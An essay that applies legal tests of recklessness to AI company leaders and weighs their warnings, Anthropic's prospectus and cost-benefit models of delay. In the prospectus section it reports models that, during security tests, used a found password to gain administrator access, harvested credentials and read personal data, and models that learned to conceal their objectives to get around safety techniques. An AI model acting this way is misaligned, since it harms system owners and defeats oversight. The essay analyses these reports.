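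In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords allowed the defendants' appeal and abandoned the *Caldwell* test. It held that someone who genuinely does not perceive a risk may show "stupidity or lack of imagination", but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. Under the new test, people are reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances they know about.

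An executive who had never thought about the dangers of AI could have been reckless under *Caldwell* if the dangers were obvious, but not under *R v G*. For executives who are aware of the danger, the English test is in some ways stricter than the American one, because it does not require a substantial risk or a gross deviation. Crosby, a law lecturer at the University of Teesside, has argued for a compromise that considers whether the defendant was capable of seeing the risk. The two boys in *R v G* would not be reckless under this test, but the head of a frontier AI company probably could be, because he or she has every means of understanding the risk.

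### Comparing a risk with the cost of avoiding it

American civil law approaches recklessness differently. Courts often consult the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. The second version defined recklessness as creating a risk substantially greater than the risk that makes conduct negligent. Section 2 of the third version focuses on how easily a person could have reduced the risk.

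*The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008) quotes the 2005 final draft, which sets two conditions for recklessness. First, the person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation. Second, the burden of taking a precaution must be so small compared with the size of the risk that failing to take it demonstrates indifference. An executive who has seen alarming test results but refuses to draw the obvious conclusion could meet the first condition.

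Under a formula judges often use, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The *Restatement* compares similar quantities for recklessness, but *B* has to be slight in comparison, not merely smaller.

A precaution that cut the risk of killing all 8 billion people from 10 percent to 9 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation. Almost any expense a company could bear would be small compared with that. Defenders of a company that skipped it would have to say that taking the precaution would cause other harm, such as delaying cures for diseases, or that it would not reduce the risk at all because a less careful rival would get ahead.

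This approach doesn't depend on whether the project as a whole is worthwhile. Ben might be right that his company should train the system and still be reckless for omitting a cheap safety test. Henderson and Twerski (2001), in *Intent and Recklessness in Torts*, welcomed an earlier draft for this reason, since they think of recklessness as gratuitously running a risk one could easily avoid. But they doubted that very small risks should count, and suggested a minimum size. Rapp shared this worry and argued that failing to prevent a small risk cheaply is inefficient but lacks the immorality people associate with recklessness. The objection is reasonable in cases about golf balls and hot coffee, but it doesn't help someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

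### Why awareness makes blame worse

One traditional reason for treating awareness as important is that blame should follow a conscious choice to do wrong. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, American criminal law theorists, base their account on *insufficient concern* for other people. Someone who knowingly risks a stranger's life for a trivial reason is treating that life as if it hardly mattered, a choice that someone unaware of the danger has not made.

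In *Retributivism Refined*, a review of Alexander and Ferzan's work, Simons explains that they define recklessness by comparing the risks people believe they are imposing with their reasons for imposing them. A person is reckless if the reasons clearly fail to justify the risks. Alexander and Ferzan think this should be the only test of criminal culpability, and would not punish negligence, however outrageous. On their view, a driver who does not know about a fault in the tyres controls the decision to drive but not the danger from the tyres.

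Whether taking a risk is reckless depends on the reasons for taking it, so even a tiny risk can be reckless. Alexander imagines a Russian roulette machine with an extremely low chance of killing its victim. Using it on an unwilling person for fun would be reckless, although most of us impose larger risks on others whenever we drive to work.

Alexander and Ferzan also think that a person is not culpable until the risk has escaped their control. They would not punish a driver who speeds around a blind bend while confident that they can stop in time. An AI executive could similarly argue that training a system is not culpable, because the dangerous step is releasing it and the company can always stop before then. But this argument fails for an executive who believes that a system might escape during training or testing, and that belief is hard to avoid after the summer of 2026.

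Critics of the account reply that oblivious people, such as the driver who turned up the radio to cover a grinding noise, can show just as little concern. Simons cites the legal theorist George Fletcher, who argued that a carmaker that never investigates safety is more culpable than one that investigates and then makes a bad trade between safety and cost. The *Model Penal Code* also makes an exception to its own rule by treating people as reckless if they miss a risk because they are drunk.

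Simons considers widening the definition of recklessness to include people who are "culpably indifferent", whether or not they are aware of the risk. He warns that the phrase is vague and that juries might use it to punish bad character. His example is a driver who carelessly runs over a child while backing out of a driveway and then laughs, which is despicable but did not cause the accident.

Sarch (2023), in *Too Objective for Culpability*, avoids some of this difficulty by basing culpability on the disregard for others that an action shows, even if the person cares less about others than the action reveals. Suppose two executives each impose a 10 percent risk for the same reason, but one would have gone ahead even at 50 percent. On Sarch's approach, that hidden willingness would not by itself make the executive more culpable for what actually happened.

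Fletcher's example of the carmakers seems only to widen the group of people who are to blame. If an executive who refuses to look into the dangers of AI is as culpable as Anna, that doesn't make Anna any less culpable.

### Must the person believe that the risk is unjustified?

Anna is unusual, because people who endanger others generally think they have a good reason. Both Amodei and Altman have defended continuing to build AI. If recklessness required believing that the risk was unjustified, almost no AI leader would be reckless. But if the risk only has to be unjustified in fact, AI leaders' belief that they are doing the right thing is no defence by itself.

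The wording of the *Model Penal Code* fits both views, because "consciously disregards" could apply to "unjustifiable" as well as to "substantial". Simons thinks the official commentary makes it fairly clear that the person needs to be aware only that the risk is substantial. But he also found a passage in the commentary, which he admits is hard to interpret, according to which jurors should consider how aware the person was of factors that made the risk unjustifiable. Some states have removed the ambiguity by defining recklessness as the conscious and unjustifiable disregard of a substantial risk.

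Joshua Dressler, another criminal law scholar, takes the opposite view. He would require proof that the person was aware of the risk's "very likely unjustifiability". A good argument for this is that if awareness matters because reckless people choose to do wrong, someone who believes an act is right has not made that choice. Failing to see that a risk is unjustified looks more like negligence, though the carelessness is about a moral question rather than a factual one.

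Simons gives an example that is difficult for Dressler's view. A speeding driver sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the man, but that the risk is worth taking. The driver sincerely thinks he is justified, yet he seems a clear example of recklessness. People who care too little about others will often conclude that endangering them is worthwhile, so the belief can itself be a symptom of insufficient concern. Similarly, under section 2.02(9) of the code, not knowing that one's conduct is a crime is generally no defence.

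However, the driver's mistake is about values. He knows the relevant facts but gives the pedestrian's life too little weight. Someone else might have decent values but be wrong about the facts. For example, one surgeon might operate because she reasonably but wrongly believes there is no safer treatment. Another might know of a safer treatment but operate because she wants to practise a new technique. Both think they are justified, but only the second shows too little concern for the patient.

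The law is more forgiving of mistakes about facts. Under the *Model Penal Code* and *R v G*, whether taking a risk was acceptable depends partly on the circumstances the person knew about. The New York decision *People v. Rypinski* sets out the state's rule that a factual mistake can be a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. A person may still need to take some care in forming the mistaken belief. According to Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-310*, written for a proposed draft of the state's penal code, people who are reckless or negligent in believing facts that would justify their conduct cannot use justification as a defence to crimes for which that kind of fault is enough.

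Moral arguments about AI should combine these rules. A leader's belief that the risk is justified should not be a defence on its own, because that would excuse anyone whose selfishness led them to sincerely believe it. But an honest mistake about the facts, made despite taking care, should count in the leader's favour.

The usual defence of the frontier companies combines a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim, which is a difficult forecast, is that rivals would otherwise build the same systems less safely. The value judgement is that the possibility of curing diseases is worth a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader who investigates properly and is still wrong about rivals has a much better answer to the charge of recklessness than one who knows the facts and undervalues other people's lives.

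### Verdicts on the three executives

The table assumes that the risk Anna, Ben and Carla are taking is in fact unjustified.

| Test | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cunningham* and *Caldwell* | Aware, so meets the test | Aware, so meets the test | Aware, so meets the test |
| *R v G* | Reckless | Reckless if taking the risk was unreasonable on what he knew | Reckless if taking the risk was unreasonable on what she knew |
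| *Model Penal Code*, as Simons reads the commentary | Reckless | Probably not, because a gross deviation would be hard to show | Probably reckless |
| *Model Penal Code*, on Dressler's view | Reckless | Not reckless | Not reckless unless she realised the risk was very likely unjustified |
| *Restatement (Third)*, section 2 | Reckless if she omitted a precaution that was very cheap for the size of the risk | Same as Anna | Same as Anna |
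| Alexander and Ferzan | Reckless | Not reckless if the facts he believed in would justify the risk | Depends on her real reasons |
| Culpable indifference | Culpable | Probably not culpable | Probably culpable |

Anna's case is harder if the risk was justified. Suppose that a much less careful company would have built the system first, and that Anna knew this but cared only about the money. Under *R v G* she might not be reckless, since taking the risk was reasonable in the circumstances she knew about. Alexander and Ferzan would still call her reckless, because they judge people by the reasons they act on. The *Model Penal Code* falls somewhere between, because a jury would weigh her purpose along with other factors.

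Ben's review protects him best against mistakes of fact. Outside experts can check his estimate of the danger, his forecast of what rivals will do and his plans for reducing the risk. They have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear for a new technology. If Ben misjudged that, the review shows that he was conscientious, but it does not make his judgement reasonable.

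How much blame Carla deserves depends on how strongly she suspected that her reasoning was flawed. If she avoided an outside review because she feared what it would find, she resembles the people whom courts call *wilfully blind* because they deliberately avoided learning the truth. Courts often punish such people as if they had known, and Carla would then deserve nearly as much blame as Anna.

She may instead not have realized that she was fooling herself. Rapp points out that drivers who know how dangerous drunk driving is often believe they will be among the lucky ones, and that someone who has often texted at the wheel without crashing may stop appreciating the danger. Years of releasing models without a disaster might have reassured Carla in the same way. She would not be reckless on Dressler's view, but she probably would be on the commentary's, because she knew about the 10 percent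 risk even though she did not know how badly she had reasoned about it. The commentary's view seems right to the extent that her reasoning gave other people's lives too little weight. Her fault is closer to negligence to the extent that she sincerely misjudged the facts, though an executive with a fortune at stake has an obvious reason to ask someone else to check.

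## What a public statement proves about belief

Anna, Ben and Carla believe there is a 10 percent risk because their cases are defined that way, but the first step of the charge against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei is to infer their beliefs from what they said. They said that AI could be catastrophic, so presumably they believed it, and still believed it when they decided to build more.

A public warning is weaker evidence that the speaker believes it if many non-believers would say the same thing. Suppose a listener initially thinks a chief executive is as likely to believe in the danger as not. If 80 percent of chief executives who believe in it would issue a warning, and 40 percent of those who don't would too because it is good for business, then hearing a warning should raise the listener's confidence from 50 to 67 percent. If only 8 percent of non-believers would issue one, the listener's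 confidence should rise to 91 percent. These figures are invented, but the dispute about AI leaders' sincerity is largely about how often a non-believer would give the same warning.

### The case that the warnings are marketing

Some critics think AI leaders would have plenty of reasons to sound alarmed even if they didn't believe their own warnings. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) also describes the warnings as advertising the technology's power. The linguist Emily Bender called them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*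 (2026).

The companies may also want influence over regulation. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. The agency's report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), added that both companies needed fresh capital before listing on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracts from military AI systems that already kill people. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years.

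Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But she declined to guess what the executives believe, and said the talk is convenient for them either way. That position is sensible, since an executive could sincerely fear extinction and also be glad that reporters have stopped asking about water use.

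In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball comes close to conceding that AI leaders are sincere. He argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond most people's comprehension, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If he is right, their fear is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, but it would still support the first step of the recklessness charge, which is about what they believe. Someone who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber is loaded, shows contempt for the stranger's life even if the gun is empty.

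### The evidence that they are sincere

Altman's warning of February 2015 is hard to explain as an advertisement for OpenAI, which did not yet exist. David Krueger, who has worked in AI since before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory that such warnings are public relations was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. Because the concerns are older than the companies, the companies did not invent them, but a particular executive could still voice them without believing them.

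If warnings of catastrophe helped sell AI, we would expect the heads of the largest technology companies to make them. Obsolete found that most of them did the opposite. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, called the worries "made up" in September 2026. This comparison is weaker than it looks because companies have different interests. A chipmaker loses from any slowdown, while a developer that keeps its models private might gain from rules that burden rivals who give theirs away. Martindale noticed roughly this split. Western frontier developers favoured outside rules, while supporters of freely downloadable models were much less keen.

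The history of the warnings is better evidence of belief. *Obsolete* observed that Altman and Amodei sounded more cheerful as their companies grew and they had investors, lawyers and regulators to consider. Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought as early as 2014 that warnings of doom were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because they might lead lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

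The warnings grew louder again just before two enormous share sales, which fits the marketing theory better. But they also had downsides for the companies. Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the warnings. Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that he also lashed out at Anthropic. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have found a safer way.

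Private remarks would reveal more than public ones because speakers have less to gain from them. An employee at one of the leading companies told Obsolete that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that the concern was usually genuine. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear. If so, a leader's public estimate of the risk may be lower than the private one, the opposite of what the marketing theory implies. But neither source names an executive, so an outsider cannot check whether this is true of Altman or Amodei.

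Resigning costs more than making a statement. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) says he left two months before it was due to vest. Goertzel, an AI researcher critical of Coxon, points out that before joining either company Coxon had links to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The links included a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that funds the movement. Goertzel considers the resignation part of an organised media campaign, but still thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The earlier links make Coxon less useful as an independent witness, since his fear did not come from what he saw inside the companies, but they do not make him less sincere.

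A resignation is evidence about the person who resigns, and Altman and Amodei have stayed. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once the share sale had made them rich. The pledge is difficult to test because nobody can offer them that exact trade.

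The evidence makes it considerably more likely that Amodei and Altman are sincere than that they are bluffing. The strongest evidence is the 2015 blog post and the warnings that angered the president, while appearances that had no downside for them add little.

### What a stated probability expresses

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put his p(doom) at between 10 and 25 percent, and explains the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei described a broader outcome to Axios. Even if he meant the same event each time, the range might mean that he changed his mind or that he does not know the probability.

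A defender could say that such a number is closer to a shrug than an estimate, and so does not show that he believes in a risk of any particular size. This is partly right. It would be silly to conclude that Musk, who has said 10 to 20 percent, is more reckless than someone who has said 10. But uncertainty about a probability does not make the risk small. Suppose an executive thinks it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and that it is 30 percent. The overall chance, on the executive's own view, is the average:

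0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%

An executive who refuses to average the two figures because both are guesses still cannot rule out a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The executive therefore has something close to the awareness that Simons thought could be enough for recklessness.

A stated probability is most useful as evidence that the speaker did not think the danger negligible. Someone who says 10 percent in earnest cannot later claim to have thought it was, even if the honest answer might as easily have been 5 or 20. Statements without a number can provide the same evidence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability for extinction, but in the same post he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

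### AI in general or the next model

An executive can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that their company's next model is. Suppose an executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and expects developers worldwide to release 40 more frontier models before the danger has passed. If every model were equally risky, each would have about a 0.56 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or one in 180. If most of the danger lay in the last few models, the next one might pose almost no risk. So the executive could sincerely say both that AI may well kill everyone and that the system now in training is safe.

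Coxon told CNN that he was scared less by what current models can do than by the prospect of companies using AI to make AI more intelligent. Similarly, Zuckerberg's reassurance in 2024 covered only the following year's work.

This gap weakens the charge of recklessness if the charge concerns a single release, but matters less if it concerns building a series of models, each of which helps make the next. Someone who expects a later model to be dangerous, and builds the first in order to reach it, can hardly claim to be unaware of where the work leads. The company could reply that it can stop before building the dangerous model, but that helps only if its leaders expect to recognise that point and to be able to stop.

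Leaders sometimes reveal what they think about their own models by how they handle them. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, a spokesperson told the Associated Press. That pause is stronger evidence of how OpenAI views those models than any remark about AI in general. Anthropic has also described some of its concerns about its own models in writing.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells them shares. American companies have to include a section on risk factors, the things that could hurt the investment. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan counted about 94 pages. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway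 AI*, counted 93 pages out of 335, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI.

The most quoted passage in Anthropic's SEC filing is more guarded than the coverage suggested. It reports concerns, raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and operate them with appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic saying that its products could pose an existential risk, but the passage is about advanced AI in general. Anthropic also reports the concerns without endorsing them, so a director who thought the chance of extinction was one in a billion could have signed the statement honestly.

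Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a parody of the prospectus six weeks earlier. In the parody, the company's management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". In a real prospectus, that sentence would have proved that management knew of the risk and accepted it. The passages that reporters have quoted from the real prospectus contain no comparable admission.

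A prospectus is a different kind of evidence from an interview. The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, whereas officers and directors have to sign a prospectus and large banks underwrite the sale. Investors who lose money can sue over important facts that a company misstated or left out. The threat of a lawsuit discourages false statements, but it also encourages lawyers to list every danger that anyone has mentioned. Tens of millions of people had seen Evan Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans, so leaving extinction out would have been difficult. The passage on extinction would probably have appeared whatever the directors believed, so it proves little about their views.

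It is also unclear when Anthropic wrote the passage. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the regulator on 1 June, three months before Coxon resigned. The September publicity cannot explain the passage if that draft already contained it, but the draft is not public.

The passages about Anthropic's own models are much better evidence. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

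The prospectus also says that Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete". Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well it has aligned them. Capabilities might also "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

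Lawyers may pad a prospectus with remote possibilities, but they have no reason to invent embarrassing facts about their client. Whoever signed the prospectus can no longer claim not to have known those facts. The signature does not show that the signer drew an alarming conclusion from them, but under the *Restatement (Third)*, knowing alarming facts can be enough to meet the knowledge requirement for recklessness.

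In a passage on insurance, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the losses. This shows that the company has considered a disaster too expensive for anyone to insure. The passage isn't really about extinction, since insurance requires survivors to make claims, and it doesn't indicate how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is.

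The document is still partly an advertisement. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay said that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

### If the warnings are insincere

A leader who means the warnings is aware of the risk, which satisfies the first step of the recklessness charge. If the warnings are only marketing, the leader is still at fault for misleading the public, including the politicians who are deciding how to regulate AI. Such warnings also mislead investors about what they are buying, if talk of doom attracts money by making the technology sound powerful.

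Critics can fault the leaders either way, but they cannot say that the same warning was both a bluff and a confession. Seymour's theory, taken literally, undermines Coxon's accusation, because a leader who privately thinks the danger is a fantasy is negligent at most, not reckless. Lying to raise a share price is bad, but much less bad than knowingly risking the death of everyone on Earth.

Executives may also exaggerate a real concern, as Krueger thought possible. An executive who believes the risk is 2 percent and says 20 has misled people about its size, but still believes there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Understatement can mislead too. If Coxon is right about what executives say in private, the investors and voters who heard the milder version have more to complain about than those who heard the alarming one.

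A leader can also escape the dilemma by honestly changing his mind. Altman may have meant it when he said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct, even if he believed the opposite in 2015. His old blog post would then prove little about what he believed when OpenAI trained its models in 2024. Recklessness requires awareness at the time of the act, so critics need a statement from around the time of each decision they condemn, and they have plenty from the autumn of 2026.

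### Half-held beliefs

Some people may acknowledge the danger without fully believing in it. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. An executive might agree in an interview that AI could end the world and then never consider it in a budget meeting.

Having stopped thinking about a known risk is a weak defence against a claim of recklessness. A driver who read and believed a mechanic's warning about the brakes still knows about the problem after he stops thinking about it. People who disregard a risk often do so by putting it out of their minds, and they can feel calm while still being aware of it. Having only a vague belief in the risk is not a much better defence, since a person can be reckless without foreseeing how the harm would happen.

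The defence is stronger for someone who merely repeats what colleagues say and would be astonished to be taken literally. That person may not believe in the danger at all. But then they should not have presented it as fact to a parliament or the United Nations, and doing so was insincere.

Decisions are the best evidence that a belief is sincere. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. The promises may be partly for show, since the companies wanted to look cautious before selling shares. But a company that stops training a model because it is worried about the danger has acted on its belief, and when training resumes, its leaders will find it hard to say that the danger never seemed quite real to them.

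## How large a risk could be justified

A leader who sincerely believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is not reckless if there are good enough reasons to run the risk. Lawyers and economists usually judge whether the reasons are good enough by comparing costs with benefits. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. His rule was that people must take a precaution if its burden is less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*). If spending $1,000 would remove a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, then not spending it is negligent under this rule, because the expected loss is $10,000.

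The formula suits barges because there are many of them, so owners who follow it will still lose a few but will come out ahead over the years. Human extinction can't be averaged out in that way because it can happen only once.

It is also unclear what to count in the loss, *L*. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If *L* includes the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future, the same chance amounts to 10 billion deaths on average. With larger estimates of the future population, the formula would forbid crossing the street, because doing so has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 deaths very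 seriously but does not think it settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a notoriously unreliable way to make decisions.

That is a problem for risks of one in a million or less, but a risk of one in ten is large enough to reason about in the ordinary way.

### The price of a year's delay

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A 10 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 820 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

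Suppose that waiting a year before building the dangerous system would let researchers cut the risk from 10 percent to 9. The delay would save 82 million lives in expectation, but some people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Even if AI would have prevented all of these deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost. In practice AI could not prevent them all, since new drugs need trials and then have to reach patients.

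The result depends on how much safety a year buys.

| Cut in risk from a year's delay | Expected lives saved | Share of a year's deaths AI would have to prevent for delay to cost more lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 164 million | More than all of them |
| 1 percentage point | 82 million | More than all of them |
| 0.5 percentage points | 41 million | 66% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | 13% |

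If AI would prevent every death, a year of extra work breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.76 percentage points, or 0.38 if AI would prevent half of all deaths. A leader who wants to go as fast as possible has to believe that a year of extra work would reduce the risk by less than that.

The calculation leaves out future generations, which makes haste look better than it should. It also leaves out wars and pandemics that advanced AI might have helped prevent during the wait, which makes delay look better than it should. And it counts every death equally, which understates the case for delay if AI brings only ordinary medical improvements, because an 80-year-old cured of cancer might gain ten years, while extinction would take about 40 from the average person. If AI brings a cure for ageing, those who die during a delay and those who die in an extinction both stand to lose centuries,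 so counting deaths equally is about right.

Safety research presumably gets harder as researchers solve the easier problems. At some point another year of delay would reduce the risk by too little to be worth the deaths, and by this calculation it would be better to go ahead even if the remaining risk was several percent. Some people will find that conclusion appalling. But until that point, even someone who thinks it would be a tragedy never to build advanced AI should want to build it more slowly. The disagreement is then much more about how fast to build it than about whether to build it.

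In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. He wants to slow down but considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats p(doom) as fixed, but it makes haste harder to defend, because waiting can help only if the odds can improve. Amodei wrote in September that another year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If a two-year delay reduced it by even three percentage points, the delay would save 246 million lives in expectation and lose at most 124 million. A company that slowed down alone might achieve much less if its rivals carried on.

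A pause is also worth little if the laboratory does nothing useful with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how quickly to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, points out that a laboratory still faces some danger while it waits and learns. Each month of waiting is worth more when the laboratory puts a larger share of its effort into safety.

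### How much risk economic growth is worth

AI companies promise prosperity as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in an economics journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI raises annual growth from the usual 2 percent to 10 percent, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and society has to choose when to stop.

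It should keep going as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk of extinction

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a person, so the left-hand side, which is the first figure divided by the second, starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

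How soon that happens depends on *risk aversion* (γ), which here measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income is equally valuable, however rich someone already is. Society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, by which time people would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side falls to 5 and society should never start.

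In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk when it adopts the technology. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for various benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For fairly cautious people, even unlimited wealth is not worth a 10 percent chance of extinction, because money can only improve their lives so much. Longer lives could justify a larger risk. Someone who might die of cancer or of AI cares mainly about the total chance of dying, so a large enough fall in the risk from cancer can make up for a rise in the risk from AI.

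Industry leaders' estimates of 10 to 25 percent fall between the middle column and the last one. Prosperity alone would not justify risks of that size to anyone with a γ of 2 or more. The case for taking them depends on very large improvements in medicine, which Jones assumes would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

Jones does not claim to know whether society should shut AI down, and says the annual risks in the simpler model are "completely made up". The models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, as Jones acknowledges, and they should accept less risk than the table shows. The models also leave out the option of waiting for the technology to become safer. Houlden (2024) added that option, then found an error in the code a year later. In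 the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Because the choice of γ matters so much, it also matters whose γ is used. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". Founders who would stake everything they own on a one-in-three chance of ruin might sincerely think the same odds reasonable for everyone else. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) raises a related worry. In its model, a risk of a few percent can be rational for humanity, but selfish people who want to survive should be willing to take bigger risks. An executive's willingness to run a risk personally is therefore poor evidence that the risk is justified.

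Anyone who defends building AI with this kind of reasoning also has to accept what it implies about precautions. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI would be worthwhile, even ignoring future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. Jones points out that the country gave up about 4 percent of its income during the Covid pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent.

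### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics such as Stuart Russell compare the development of AI to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, thinks this is the wrong comparison. A healthy person has nothing to gain from Russian roulette, but everyone alive today is going to die anyway. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

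In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent.

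The model compares building now with never building. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best time is after more than nine years, and if it starts at 5 percent, it is best to launch immediately. He also thinks a pause is most useful once the system exists and researchers can study it directly, so he favours moving quickly at first and slowing down near the end.

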